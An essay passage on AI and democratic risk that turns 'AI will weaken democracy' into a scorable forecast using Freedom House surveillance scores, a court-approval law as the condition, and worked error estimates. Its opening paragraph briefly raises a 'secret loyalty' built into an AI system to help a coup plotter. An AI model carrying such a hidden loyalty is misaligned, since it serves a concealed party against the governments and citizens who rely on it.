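The record of past predictions provides no evidence on whether AI will enable coups. The best reason to doubt it is that a plotter's opponents would also have AI, and that armies buy from competing suppliers, which makes a secret loyalty built into one AI system less useful. This protection depends on policy, and existing law does little to secure it. The European Union's AI Act bans social scoring and most live facial recognition by police in public places, but it exempts military and national security uses. The lack of evidence does not show that the risk is low, and a person who would prepare for a 2% risk of losing an elected government should not ignore this one because earlier technologies provide no precedent.

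### A vague prediction made checkable

"AI will weaken democracy" fails the first test of a prediction, because no event would show that it was wrong. Turning it into something that can be scored takes five choices:

1. One route by which it might happen. Here it is cheap monitoring.
2. A measure kept by someone else. In its yearly reports on internet freedom, Freedom House scores each country on whether state surveillance violates users' privacy.
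3. A date, which here is the report for 2031.
4. A condition on policy. Here it is whether a law in force by the end of 2028 requires a court's approval before officials use AI to search bulk data about people they do not suspect of a crime.
5. A probability for each side of the condition.

The prediction might then read: "Each country whose internet Freedom House rated free in 2025 has a 30% chance, or 15% if it has such a law, of getting a lower surveillance score in 2031 than in 2025, with AI monitoring among the reasons given."

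Both probabilities are rough judgements. Conditions worsened in 39% of countries in the 2025 report, but that figure covers every aspect of internet freedom, in countries of all kinds. A single score is less likely to change in any one year, though it has more chances to change over six years.

Suppose 12 of these countries have no such law and eight do. The prediction implies that scores will fall in about four countries in the first group (12 × 0.30 = 3.6) and about one in the second (8 × 0.15 = 1.2). If scores fell in ten countries without the law, the forecaster was clearly too optimistic.

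Showing that the law makes a difference is much harder. The predicted gap between the two groups is 15 percentage points, but its standard error is about 18 points (√(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 12 + 0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 8)). Reducing the error to half the gap would take about 60 countries in each group, and Freedom House covers only 72 in total.

Even if there is a clear gap, the law might not have caused it, because governments that pass such laws are probably more careful about surveillance anyway. Comparing countries where a bill passed or failed by a few votes would be fairer, since chance would have played a larger part in which countries got the law.
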